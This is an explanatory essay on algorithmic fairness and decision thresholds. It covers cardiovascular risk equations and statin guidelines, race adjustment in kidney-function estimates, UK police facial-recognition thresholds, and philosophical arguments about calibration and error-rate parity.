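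In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues tested whether fairness-constrained training improves on ordinary training for models of heart disease risk. They compared groups defined by race, ethnicity, sex and conditions such as diabetes and kidney disease. Some training methods penalized unequal performance, and others aimed to improve results for whichever group the model served worst. These methods typically gave no group a higher net benefit than ordinary training followed by a well-chosen threshold. Pfohl and colleagues recommend that developers concentrate on calibrated models that predict well for every group.

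Net benefit does not measure whether error rates are equal, which some people value for its own sake. But supporters of fairness constraints usually hope to help the disadvantaged group, and in these experiments the constraints generally did not. The conclusion depends on the outcome being recorded equally well in every group and on the threshold not being constrained by capacity. The first condition may not hold if doctors miss more heart disease in some groups than in others. Pfohl and colleagues also accept that a single threshold can look fairer than it is when the model does not capture differences between patients with the same score.

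### A new model under the old threshold

In 2023 the American Heart Association introduced new equations, PREVENT, based on recent data from more than three million adults. PREVENT includes kidney function and does not use race. Anderson, Wilson and Sussman (2024), in *Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Estimates*, calculated that PREVENT lowered the average risk estimate from 8.0% to 4.3% for Americans aged 40 to 75, and from 10.9% to 5.1% for black adults.

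Anderson and colleagues estimated that if doctors adopted PREVENT and kept the threshold of 7.5%, 17.3 million people would no longer meet the criteria for a statin, including 4.1 million who were already taking one. Diao and colleagues, who counted everyone already taking a statin as eligible, put the number losing eligibility at 14.3 million. They estimated that this change would lead to 77,000 more heart attacks and strokes over ten years, and 57,800 fewer new cases of diabetes, a known side effect of statins.

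No patient's health had changed. Whether the lost prescriptions would have been a mistake depends on the right threshold for real risk. If it was 7.5%, the old equations had led doctors to overprescribe, and PREVENT would correct that. If it was the 4% or 5% doctors had unknowingly been using, the threshold on the new score needed to be lower.

### The 2026 guideline

The March 2026 guideline adopted PREVENT and lowered the thresholds. Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* summarizes the new categories, which the table compares with the old ones.

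| Category | Pooled cohort equations | PREVENT | Advice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | below 5% | below 3% | Healthier habits; a statin is reasonable for some people aged 30 to 59 |
| Borderline | 5% to 7.5% | 3% to 5% | Consider a statin after a discussion |
| Intermediate | 7.5% to 20% | 5% to 10% | Start a statin |
| High | 20% or more | 10% or more | Start a high-intensity statin |

Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2026) gives two main reasons for the new thresholds. Trials found that the benefits of statins exceed the harms for people with a ten-year risk of 3% or more. The guideline would also advise about as many people to consider a statin at a PREVENT threshold of 3% as it did at the old threshold of 5%. Only the first is a reason to treat people at that risk, because the second just preserves earlier practice. Lowering the main threshold from 7.5% to 5% may change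 how the guideline weighs benefits against harms less than the numbers suggest, because the old equations' threshold of 7.5% corresponded to a real risk of about 4.2% to 5.4%.

The lower threshold did not fully offset the lower scores. Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, estimated that switching equations removed 10.4 million people from the group taking or advised to take statins, and that lowering the threshold to 5% brought back 7.4 million. *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* also found a small reduction in recommendations in a multi-ethnic group of patients followed over time, with few associated heart attacks or strokes.

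The table shows the change in the share of each group taking or advised to take a statin, in percentage points. The first column comes from the 2024 study by Diao and colleagues and the others from the 2026 one. The last column compares everyone for whom a statin is at least reasonable under the new guideline with everyone at or above the old threshold of 5%.

| Group | PREVENT with a threshold of 7.5% | PREVENT with a threshold of 5% | All the 2026 criteria |
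|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | −6.6 | −0.9 | +11.0 |
| Black | −9.9 | −4.3 | +6.2 |
| Hispanic | −5.1 | −1.1 | +12.1 |
| White | −8.0 | −1.5 | +12.5 |

Black adults lose the most or gain the least in every column. Lowering the shared threshold increases the number of people treated, but it cannot undo a change in scores that affected one group more than the others.

The large gains in the last column come mostly from a second score, which estimates risk over 30 years. A statin is now reasonable for people aged 30 to 59 with a low ten-year risk if their 30-year risk is at least 10%, and most people aged 40 to 59 reach that threshold. Diao and colleagues estimate that the full criteria add 20.8 million people to those eligible. The American College of Cardiology's *NHANES Analyses Shed Light on Expanded Statin Eligibility, Treatment Gaps* (2026) reports another team's count of 21.5 million newly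 eligible people, and its *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports an estimate of nearly 25 million. The national survey behind these figures has no 30-year outcomes, so Diao and colleagues could not check whether the 30-year score is calibrated for the people it would bring into treatment.

### Calibration by race after PREVENT

The old equations seem to have overestimated risk slightly less for black adults than for white adults, so greater losses for black adults do not appear fair by the standard of equal risk. Diao and colleagues cite tests in which PREVENT's developers compared predicted and actual risks. The "calibration slope", which is above 1 when predictions are too low and below 1 when they are too high, was 1.26 for black adults and 1.06 for white adults with PREVENT, and 0.56 and 0.52 with the old equations. Multiplying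 each threshold by the slope gives a rough estimate of the real risk at that threshold.

| Score and threshold | Real risk, black adults | Real risk, white adults |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled cohort equations, 7.5% | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| PREVENT, 7.5% | 9.5% | 8.0% |
| PREVENT, 5% | 6.3% | 5.3% |

The old equations were badly miscalibrated, but by similar amounts for both races, so doctors recommended statins to black and white patients at about the same real risk. PREVENT is much better calibrated for white adults, but to reach the 5% threshold, a black patient now needs a real risk about one percentage point higher than a white patient's. To treat both at a real risk of 5.3%, doctors would have to lower the PREVENT threshold for black patients to about 4.2%.

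This calculation depends on one set of tests, and a slope may not apply equally at every score. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* (Wright, McCoy and colleagues, 2025) cites another evaluation in which PREVENT underestimated risk for white, black and Hispanic people alike. The developers also had reason to leave race out, since it is a poor stand-in for the genes, behaviour and effects of racism that might explain differences in risk. PREVENT can instead use an index of neighbourhood deprivation. Among patients at a Tennessee medical centre, Wright and colleagues found that the index lowered scores only for those who were not black, which narrowed but did not close the racial gap in the effect of the new equations.

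Wright and colleagues also show how much the choice of threshold affects comparisons between groups. Among 36,430 patients not taking statins, using PREVENT with the old threshold of 7.5% reduced statin eligibility by 81% for black patients and 78% for all patients. With a threshold of 3%, it reduced eligibility by 4.7% for black patients but raised it by 32.7% for white patients.

The effect on a group depends on how far its members' scores move and how many of them are near the threshold. Patients aged 70 to 75 had the largest fall in average score, from 18.8% to 8.1%, but many remained above the 7.5% threshold. Patients in their forties had an average score of only 2.1% under the old equations, and it fell by less than one percentage point. The number eligible in this group still fell by 98%, because almost all of those who had qualified were close to the threshold.

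### Race in kidney-function equations

PREVENT is part of a wider move away from race-based tools. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a review by a health policy research organization, describes a growing number of medical specialties and institutions that have made this change. However, The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) cites a March 2025 count of 42 risk calculators that still used race or ethnicity.

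For years, doctors used an equation to estimate how well a patient's kidneys filtered blood, and raised the result for black patients. According to CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, a patient who is not yet on dialysis needs an estimate below 20 to earn priority on the transplant waiting list. If the adjustment raised the estimate by 16%, a black patient with an unadjusted result of 18 would get an estimate of 20.9 and have to wait, while a white patient with the same unadjusted result would qualify. Applying a separate threshold of 17.2 to the unadjusted result for black patients would have had the same effect, but hospitals would have found it much harder to defend in public.

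The organization that runs the transplant network banned race-based estimates in July 2022. In January 2023 it told hospitals to review their waiting lists and credit black patients for lost time. Good Morning America reported that one patient's starting date moved from 2019 to 2015. According to research described by the American Kidney Fund, more than 21,000 people had their waiting times reduced, by just over a year and a half on average. The research also linked the policy to about five more transplants for every 1,000 listings of black patients.

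The threshold of 20 stayed the same. Kidney patients qualify with a low score, and the race adjustment had raised black patients' scores, so removing it helped them qualify. Heart patients qualify for a statin with a high score. Including race had raised black patients' scores there too, so removing it made them less likely to qualify. Removing race from an equation can therefore increase or reduce a group's access to treatment, and it does not guarantee a more accurate score. For kidneys, the test is whether black and white patients with the same estimate have the same directly measured kidney function.

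Hospitals also had to choose between race-free equations. One uses creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and another adds a protein called cystatin C. In UCSF's *For Black Patients, Nixing ‘Race Adjustment’ May Improve Kidney Transplant Odds* (2022), the researcher Ku reports that the creatinine equation may do the most to reduce racial differences in the waiting time patients build up before dialysis. A difference remained with the combined equation. An earlier study by Ku suggested registering black patients at a slightly higher level of kidney function than white patients. That would be a group-specific threshold in the opposite direction from the one implicit in the old equation.

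## Police face searches and a raised threshold

British police can try to identify a suspect by comparing a picture, such as a still from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Software from Cognitec scores each photograph for similarity to the picture and returns those that score above a threshold. In autumn 2024 police leaders raised the threshold because the software produced more false matches for some groups than for others. They reversed the change the following month.

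According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software, police run about 25,000 of these searches a month. A trained operator compares the faces and passes any convincing match to an investigating officer, who must look for other evidence before acting. The main risk is to people in the database, who can become suspects because they look like someone else.

### False positive rates at each threshold

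The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned the tests from the National Physical Laboratory, the country's national measurement institute. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes searches for 401 volunteers, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, in a database of about 180,000 custody images. The database had roughly equal numbers of images of Asian, black and white women and men. It also contained another photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches, but not in 3,914 others.

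Here the false positive rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that return at least one face. The true positive rate is the share of searches for people in the database that return the right person.

| | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| False positive rate, Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
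| False positive rate, black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| False positive rate, black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| False positive rate, white women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| False positive rate, white men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| False positive rate, everyone | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| True positive rate, everyone | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |

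A threshold of 0.90 eliminated false positives but made missed matches more common, at rates that differed by race. The true positive rate at that threshold was 98% for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for black people.

These rates may not apply to police work. The volunteers' photographs were mostly clear, and a blurred image can lower the score of a true match. The police database is also about 100 times as large, so the software has many more chances to find a lookalike, and false positive rates at a given threshold are probably higher.

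### Absolute and relative gaps

Raising the threshold narrows the difference between black and white women's false positive rates but increases their ratio.

| Threshold | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 56.7 percentage points | 4.8 |
| 0.75 | 35.3 percentage points | 12 |
| 0.80 | 9.8 percentage points | 99 |
| 0.85 | 1.2 percentage points | undefined, because the rate for white women is zero |

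In 1,000 searches for black women who are not in the database, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 would reduce false positives from 716 to 99. The same number of searches for white women would produce 1 false positive instead of 149. Black women would therefore see the largest drop in false positives, even though the ratio of their false positives to white women's would rise about 20-fold, from about 5 to 99. Raising the COMPAS threshold from 5 to 8 had a similar but milder effect.

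The ratio of 99 is also very imprecise. The rate for white women is rounded to 0.1%, so the unrounded figure could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15%, which would put the ratio between about 66 and 198. The difference between the two rates would be close to ten percentage points anywhere in that range. Sampling error makes the ratio even more uncertain.

The difference is more useful for deciding whether to raise the threshold, because it shows how many more false matches one group faces. The ratio shows how unequally the remaining errors are split between the groups, and an unequal split is a reason to look for better software even when errors are rare.

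Who appears in false matches also depends on whom the police search for, because the software usually returns people of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the picture. The National Physical Laboratory estimated the effect if searches followed the pattern of arrests, with black women accounting for about 1% of arrests among the six groups. With no threshold, every search returns someone, and black women would be 4% of the top-ranked false matches. A threshold of 0.70 would raise their share to 9%, but only 13% of searches for people not in the database would return anyone. The number of black women ranked first in 1,000 such searches would therefore fall from about 40 to about 12.

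### Why police reversed the change

Wilding and Boffey revealed the reversal in December 2025 in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches returning possible matches fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now produced little of use, and the council restored the old threshold the next month. According to the council's own documents, the higher threshold had significantly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and sex.

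At 25,000 searches a month, a fall from 56% to 14% means about 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match. The published figures do not include how many of those matches were correct. If a tenth were, police would lose about 1,050 real leads a month under the higher threshold and avoid 9,450 false ones. If half were, they would lose 5,250 real leads and avoid the same number of false ones.

In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 removed more than 90% of the false positives and less than 1% of the true matches. This suggests that most of the lost results were false. But forces may be right that they lost many real leads, because true matches from poor images tend to have lower scores. Police could check this by repeating the searches at both thresholds for solved cases in which they know who was in the picture.

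The argument for the lower threshold is that a missed match can leave a violent offender unidentified, while a false match does little harm if an officer rejects it. The Home Office told Wilding and Boffey that trained officers review every result before taking further action. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of facial recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, replied that convenience is a weak reason to override fundamental rights, and that false matches also waste police time. Nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match. A false match can also harm someone who is not arrested. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, says officers detained him for 30 minutes after live facial recognition cameras, a different system from police face searches, misidentified him.

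The disagreement is partly about how harmful false matches are compared with missed ones, a comparison like the one in the cost-loss rule for weather forecasts. A low threshold is much easier to defend if officers reliably reject false matches than if they treat the software's suggestions as evidence.

### Turning similarity into probability

Each algorithm scores similarity on its own scale, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that two photographs show the same person. When the National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested software from another company, Idemia, one of the thresholds was 3981. An auditor therefore cannot check calibration by comparing these scores directly with the share of correct matches.

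But outcome data can be used to convert a score into a probability. Take all searches whose best match falls in some range of scores. Let m be the share of searches in that range when the person is in the database, and n the share when the person is not. If the person is in the database for a share π of all searches, then

P(best match is correct) = πm / (πm + (1 − π)n).

For black women, the true positive rate is 99.4% at a threshold of 0.80 and 98.0% at 0.85, so m is 1.4% for the range between them. The false positive rate falls from 9.9% to 1.2%, so n is 8.7%. If half of all searches are for people in the database, the chance that a match in this range is correct is 1.4/(1.4 + 8.7), or 14%. The table gives the same calculation for white women and for two other ranges.

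| Score of the best match | Chance it is correct, black women | Chance it is correct, white women |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 0.80 | below 1% | 9% |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 14% | 95% |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 87% | about 100% |

These estimates are rough because 1.4% of the searches for black women is only about seven searches. But a gap between 14% and 95% is strong evidence that the similarity score fails even the weaker form of calibration. Infra-marginality alone therefore cannot explain the unequal false positive rates.

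A shared similarity threshold therefore requires stronger evidence for some groups than for others, as a shared BMI threshold does in diabetes screening. To apply the same standard of evidence to every group, police would need a higher threshold for black women. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.85 for them would lower their false positive rate from 9.9% to 1.2% and their true positive rate from 99.4% to 98.0%.

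The probability also depends on π. If only one search in ten is for someone in the database, a match scoring between 0.80 and 0.85 is correct about 2% of the time for black women and 67% of the time for white women. A conversion that works for shoplifting, where many suspects are repeat offenders, could be badly wrong for crimes whose suspects have rarely been in custody.

### FairCal

Setting thresholds by ethnicity and sex would require someone to classify the person in each picture. Salvador, Cairns and colleagues avoided this in *FairCal* (2022), a method for face verification, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. A neural network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and the similarity score measures how closely two lists agree. FairCal converts the score into a probability as follows:

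1. Sort a collection of photographs into clusters of similar lists, without using anyone's ethnicity or sex.
2. For each cluster, take pairs that include at least one of its photographs, and fit a curve giving the chance that a pair with a given similarity shows the same person.
3. For a new pair, find the cluster of each photograph and convert the similarity score using each cluster's curve.
4. Average the two probabilities, giving more weight to the cluster with more data.

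Suppose a similarity of 0.8 is common between strangers in one cluster and rare in another. FairCal might convert it to a 15% probability of a match in the first cluster and 95% in the second. A shared threshold of 50% would then reject a pair with that similarity in the first cluster and accept one in the second, so each cluster in effect gets its own similarity threshold.

Salvador and colleagues reported that FairCal, which does not require retraining the neural network, improved overall accuracy and calibration within groups, and significantly reduced the gaps between groups' false positive rates. Calibration does not generally equalize false positive rates, as COMPAS showed. But benchmarks for face verification usually contain the same proportion of matching pairs in every group, so error rates do not differ because of base rates.

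Police could not apply the published method unchanged, because it compares one pair of photographs, while a search picks the best match from millions. They would need to fit the curves to the results of real searches, including searches with poor images and searches for people not in the database.

### Disclosure and inspection since 2025

The Home Office published the test results on 4 December 2025. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, ministers had known of the bias since October 2024, and the laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025. The ICO, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only the week before it responded. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called the delay disappointing.

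The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. But the *Summary* says that at the police setting, the software finds a true match in over 99% of searches for people in the database. The laboratory measured a true positive rate of only 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85, so the police threshold is probably close to 0.80 or lower. The Home Office had also bought a replacement algorithm, which it said police could use at settings with no significant differences between groups. It planned to test the replacement in police work in early 2026.

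In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and some acted without enough further checks. In a few cases, officers relied on matches so heavily that they took inappropriate action. These findings weaken the argument that human review keeps the harm from false positives small.

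CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face-comparison software, gives the inspectorate's figures for the year to March 2026. Police made 291,341 searches, and 74% returned at least one possible match. The rate was 56% before the threshold rose in 2024, although the two figures may not cover the same searches. The inspectors also found that police did not always record their use of the software, which makes it hard to count the people who wrongly came under suspicion.

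The government plans a law to regulate police use of facial recognition. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

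## Hedden's coins and whether fairness requires calibration

The police face-search software fails even the weaker form of calibration. COMPAS comes close to meeting it, but its error rates differ by race. Whether either fact makes a score unfair depends on what fairness requires. Real cases are a poor guide to this because people also disagree about policing, courts and past injustice. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, by the philosopher Brian Hedden (2021), presents a simpler, invented case in which the predictions seem entirely fair.

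### People, coins and rooms

An organizer randomly gives each person a coin and randomly assigns them to room A or room B. Every coin has a label showing its true chance of landing heads. The predictor uses this chance as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above a threshold of 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method would predict better on average.

Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply. In room A, 9 of the 12 people and 1 of the 8 get heads, and in room B, 6 of the first 10 and 4 of the other 10 do, so the base rate is 50% in both rooms.

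Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria of fairness, and the predictor meets only one of them, calibration within groups. Each of the other ten requires the values in one row of this table to be equal across the rooms.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
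| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share who get tails among people predicted tails | 88% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| Number predicted heads divided by number who get heads | 1.2 | 1 |

The first two rows depend only on the scores, and the other eight also depend on the threshold. Under the impossibility theorems, a calibrated score can have equal averages when base rates are equal, but the coins show that equal base rates don't guarantee equal averages. The rooms differ because every coin in room A is easier to predict than any coin in room B, which is another case of infra-marginality.

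A predictor could give room A the same error rates as room B only by predicting less accurately there. It would have to predict heads for a random 63% of the people with 0.75 coins and a random 30% of those with 0.125 coins. The expected number of mistakes in room A would double from four to eight, without benefiting anyone in room B.

### What the coins prove

A condition is necessary for fairness only if every fair predictor meets it, so a single fair predictor that violates it, however unrealistic, shows that it isn't necessary. If the coin predictor is fair, none of the ten criteria it violates is necessary for fairness.

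The coin example leaves open whether fairness requires calibration within groups. Hedden gives a separate argument that it does. If calibration fails, the same score is evidence of a different risk depending on a person's group, and this seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group. He adds that fairness may require only the weaker form, with equal outcome rates across groups at each score, because matching the score to that rate is a matter of accuracy. He also thinks calibration is not sufficient for fairness, since a calibrated predictor could be unfair in ways that statistics about scores and outcomes do not reveal.

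Hedden accepts that unequal error rates can still be evidence of unfairness. If an organizer randomly divided the 40 people in his example into two rooms of 20, the chance of exactly this split would be about one in 138 billion. Chance rarely produces large gaps between large groups, so when two races have very different error rates, the difference usually has a cause worth looking for.

Calibration can also conflict with a rule against using group membership. Hedden imagines that the coins have no labels, but that every coin in room A has a 10% chance of landing heads and every coin in room B has a 30% chance. If the rooms are the same size, a predictor that ignores which room people are in can give everyone a score of 20%, which is calibrated overall but too high for room A and too low for room B. To be calibrated within each room, a predictor must use which room each person is in. Hedden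 would be inclined to give up that rule before giving up calibration.

Hedden's argument concerns predictions, and a decision based on a fair prediction can still be unfair. He compares the problem to a congestion charge that burdens poor drivers heavily. The city could keep the charge and cut those drivers' income tax, instead of complicating the charge with exemptions. Likewise, a government could leave a fair score alone and address injustice through reparations, criminal justice reform or different thresholds for different groups. His defence of calibration therefore applies to the score and leaves the choice of threshold open.

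### Long's argument about thresholds

In *Fairness in machine learning*, Robert Long (2020) defends calibration with an argument about decisions. Anyone who acts on an uncertain prediction exposes people to the risk of a mistake. Long considers the procedure fair if it gives proper weight to those people's interests, and the decision maker sets that weight by choosing a threshold.

In the simplest version of Long's account, the harm of each kind of error determines the best threshold, as in the cost-loss rule. If needless detention is four times as bad as a missed rearrest, the threshold is 80%. Whatever their base rates, groups should have the same threshold unless the harms differ between them.

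Suppose a score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60% for black defendants. A court that doesn't know this detains everyone who scores 8. At that score, 40% of the black defendants it detains would not have been rearrested, compared with 20% of the white defendants. The court could have made the same decisions using a calibrated score, with a threshold of 60% for black defendants and 80% for white defendants. But a 60% threshold implies that needless detention is only one and a half times as bad as a missed rearrest, while an 80% threshold implies that it is four times as bad. The court is acting as if black defendants' liberty mattered less, although nobody chose that. A shared BMI threshold for diabetes screening has a similar effect.

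This makes calibration necessary only when the thresholds are otherwise right. As Long notes, a miscalibrated score might happen to produce the group-specific thresholds that a court should use. A court can also combine a calibrated score with an unfair threshold, or choose a score that is needlessly inaccurate for everyone.

Long denies that unequal false positive rates are unfair in themselves. His example is a teacher with two sections of students. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, while in section 2 the numbers are reversed. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2, and in both sections 20% of the Bs are mistakes. Among papers that deserved an A, 2 of 20 got a B in section 1 and 4 of 10 did in section 2, so the false positive rates are 10% and 40%. Filbert, a student in section 2 who deserved an A, complains that he was four times as likely to get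 the wrong grade. Long replies that the teacher would have graded his paper the same way in section 1, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been there and no complaint about fairness between the sections.

The example is flawed because the teacher is calibrated only for Bs. An A is correct for 18 of 20 papers in section 1 but for only 6 of 10 in section 2. To make both grades equally reliable in both sections, the teacher would need to give about 24 Bs in section 2, which would raise the false positive rate there to about 49%, so the flaw doesn't weaken Long's main point. Filbert can still ask why so many good papers in his section looked like B papers. If the teacher misunderstood a topic that only section 2 studied, Filbert has a real complaint, and he would have discovered it by looking into the unequal error rates.

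Long also imagines a city that gives cash to people at high risk of rearrest, so a high score brings a benefit. Equal false positive rates would then require a higher threshold for black people, and some of them would get nothing while white people at the same risk got money. Someone who favours equal false positive rates in COMPAS because they help a disadvantaged group would have to oppose them here.

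According to Long, equal rates look attractive because they are right in a different situation. Suppose an organizer knows that 50 men and 100 women are short enough for a caving trip, but has only 120 places. A fair lottery gives each person a 20% chance of missing out, whatever their sex. A court can't hold such a lottery among harmless defendants because it doesn't know who they are.

Long allows error rates to influence the threshold indirectly. If each additional needless detention does more damage in a community where such detentions are already common, the threshold there should be higher.

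### Predictions based on other people

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that a coin's label describes that coin alone, and that someone could check it by tossing the coin a thousand times. Nobody can release a defendant repeatedly to measure their risk, so the developers of COMPAS and most other predictive models estimate a person's risk from what similar people did.

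Viganò and colleagues think this difference matters morally. They compare two ways of pricing a driver's insurance, one based only on that driver's record and one based on accidents among people of the same age and sex. The second makes a careful driver pay for what others did. Several philosophers have argued that people have a right to be treated as individuals, which group-based predictions seem to violate. The right is not absolute. A doctor, for example, may override it to save a patient's life. But when an institution overrides it, fairness might also require that the harm from mistakes be proportionate across groups, and equalized odds might be the way to achieve that. Viganò and colleagues argue only that Hedden's coin example cannot rule out equalized odds as a requirement of fairness for group-based predictions, and they don't claim to have shown that it is one.

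Hedden partly answers this with a second version of his example. He takes any calibrated predictor of reoffending or default, allows that past injustice may have affected people's characteristics, and again assigns the people to rooms at random. Error rates can differ between the rooms, but nobody is treated unfairly because of their room. This is true even if the predictor was trained on other people's data, so such training alone doesn't make equal error rates between every pair of groups necessary for fairness.

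Viganò and colleagues could limit their claim to groups such as races, since nobody has been oppressed for belonging to a particular room. Hedden accepts this difference, and also that race influences how people behave and which characteristics a predictor can use. The remaining disagreement is whether a history of injustice creates a duty to share errors equally. The objection begins with how developers build the score, but a court could meet the proposed requirement by changing its thresholds.

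### Hellman's ratio of errors

Deborah Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives is an important reason to suspect unfairness, though it is not itself unfair. The difference might show, for example, that a court errs toward caution with one race and toward leniency with another. Loi and Heitz (2022) write in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that Hellman considers equal predictive accuracy relevant mainly to what a decision maker should believe, rather than to what they should do, so her argument is about the decision threshold.

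In ProPublica's data, COMPAS with a threshold of 5 produced 805 false positives and about 530 false negatives for black defendants, compared with 349 and about 460 for white defendants. That is about 1.5 false positives per false negative for black defendants and about 0.8 for white defendants. This pattern could come from a court that cared less about jailing harmless black defendants, or from one that used the same threshold for everyone.

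The coins show that the ratio of false positives to false negatives can be very misleading. A threshold of 0.5 treats the two kinds of error as equally bad in both rooms, yet room A has three false positives for every false negative and room B has equal numbers. An auditor who can read an algorithm's thresholds and check its calibration has better evidence than the ratio. When a judge decides by impression and records no threshold, the ratio may be among the best evidence available. Hellman also notes that improving overall accuracy reduces the unfairness the ratio indicates, and she argues that American law is less of a barrier to using race to improve accuracy than many designers assume.

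### When miscalibration is harmless

Loi and Heitz argue that miscalibration between groups is unfair in some settings but not in others. They define unfairness as wrongful discrimination, which usually involves treating people worse because they belong to a socially important group, in a way that leaves the group worse off.

In Loi and Heitz's first case, Ann and Bob use a service that gives each film a score, which they both read as their chance of enjoying it. Enjoying a film is worth 1, watching one they don't enjoy is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0, so each of them should watch when the chance is above 50%. The scores are calibrated for women but not for men. If all true chances from 0 to 100% are equally common, Ann gains an average of 0.25 per film offered. If the service adds 20 percentage points to men's scores, Bob will watch every film with a true chance above 30%, and his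 average gain will be 0.21. Men are worse off because the service gives them worse information, which Loi and Heitz count as discrimination.

Equal error rates would not fix this, because two groups could make the same number of mistakes and still lose different amounts. Watching a film with a 10% chance of success loses 0.8 on average, while watching one with a 40% chance loses only 0.2.

In the second case, a judge sees only whether a defendant is "high risk" or "low risk". The labels come from a calibrated score, with different thresholds for men and women that equalize the error rates. A high-risk label therefore means a different chance of reoffending for each sex. Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm whenever the judge keeps someone in prison who would not reoffend. Such people face the same chance of that harm whether they are men or women, so Loi and Heitz conclude that nobody suffers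 discrimination.

This second case is a weaker challenge to Hedden than it seems, because the underlying score is still calibrated and only the labels have unequal predictive values, which Hedden already allows. Loi and Heitz reply that the label is what affects prisoners, and that a miscalibrated score with one threshold could produce the same labels. That is true, but then the fairness of the result depends on the decisions, and Long would ask whether the thresholds behind them are justified.

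The harm is also equal only among people who would not reoffend, and it can differ across all defendants. If the false positive rate is 30% in two groups with base rates of 51% and 39%, the judge needlessly imprisons about 15 of every 100 defendants in the first group and 18 of every 100 in the second.

### Lippert-Rasmussen's job applicants

In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen describes a case in which nobody adjusts a threshold. A job attracts 500 men and 500 women. Past sexism kept women from getting the necessary experience, so 180 of the men but only 20 of the women are qualified. A hiring committee judges each application correctly 90% of the time, whatever the applicant's sex.

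| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants the committee accepts | 162 of 180 | 18 of 20 |
| Unqualified applicants the committee accepts | 32 of 320 | 48 of 480 |
| False positive and false negative rates | 10% | 10% |
| Share of accepted applicants who are qualified | 84% | 27% |

Researchers often test for bias in hiring by sending employers identical applications under male and female names. They would find no bias here, because changing the name would not change the verdict. Yet the committee's verdict fails calibration, since "qualified" is right much more often for men. Lippert-Rasmussen asks why the same pattern would be unfair in sentencing if it is not unfair to men here. The sentencing case involves an algorithm, punishment and a decision by the state, but he is not convinced that any of these makes the difference.

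Someone who ignored sex would give every accepted applicant a 69% chance of being qualified, because 180 of the 260 are. Correcting the verdicts to be calibrated within groups would change this to 84% for men and 27% for women. An employer with a threshold of 50% would then reject all 66 women, including the 18 who are qualified. The employer would have to count an applicant's sex against her, as in Hedden's example of unlabelled coins.

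Lippert-Rasmussen also turns Long's argument about Filbert against calibration. An unqualified man might complain that a larger share of the accepted women than of the accepted men are unqualified. But if he had been an equally unqualified woman, his chance of being mistakenly accepted would still have been 10%. He has no reason to wish he were in the other group, so by Long's reasoning he has no complaint. Lippert-Rasmussen tentatively concludes that miscalibration is unfair unless it results from different base rates.

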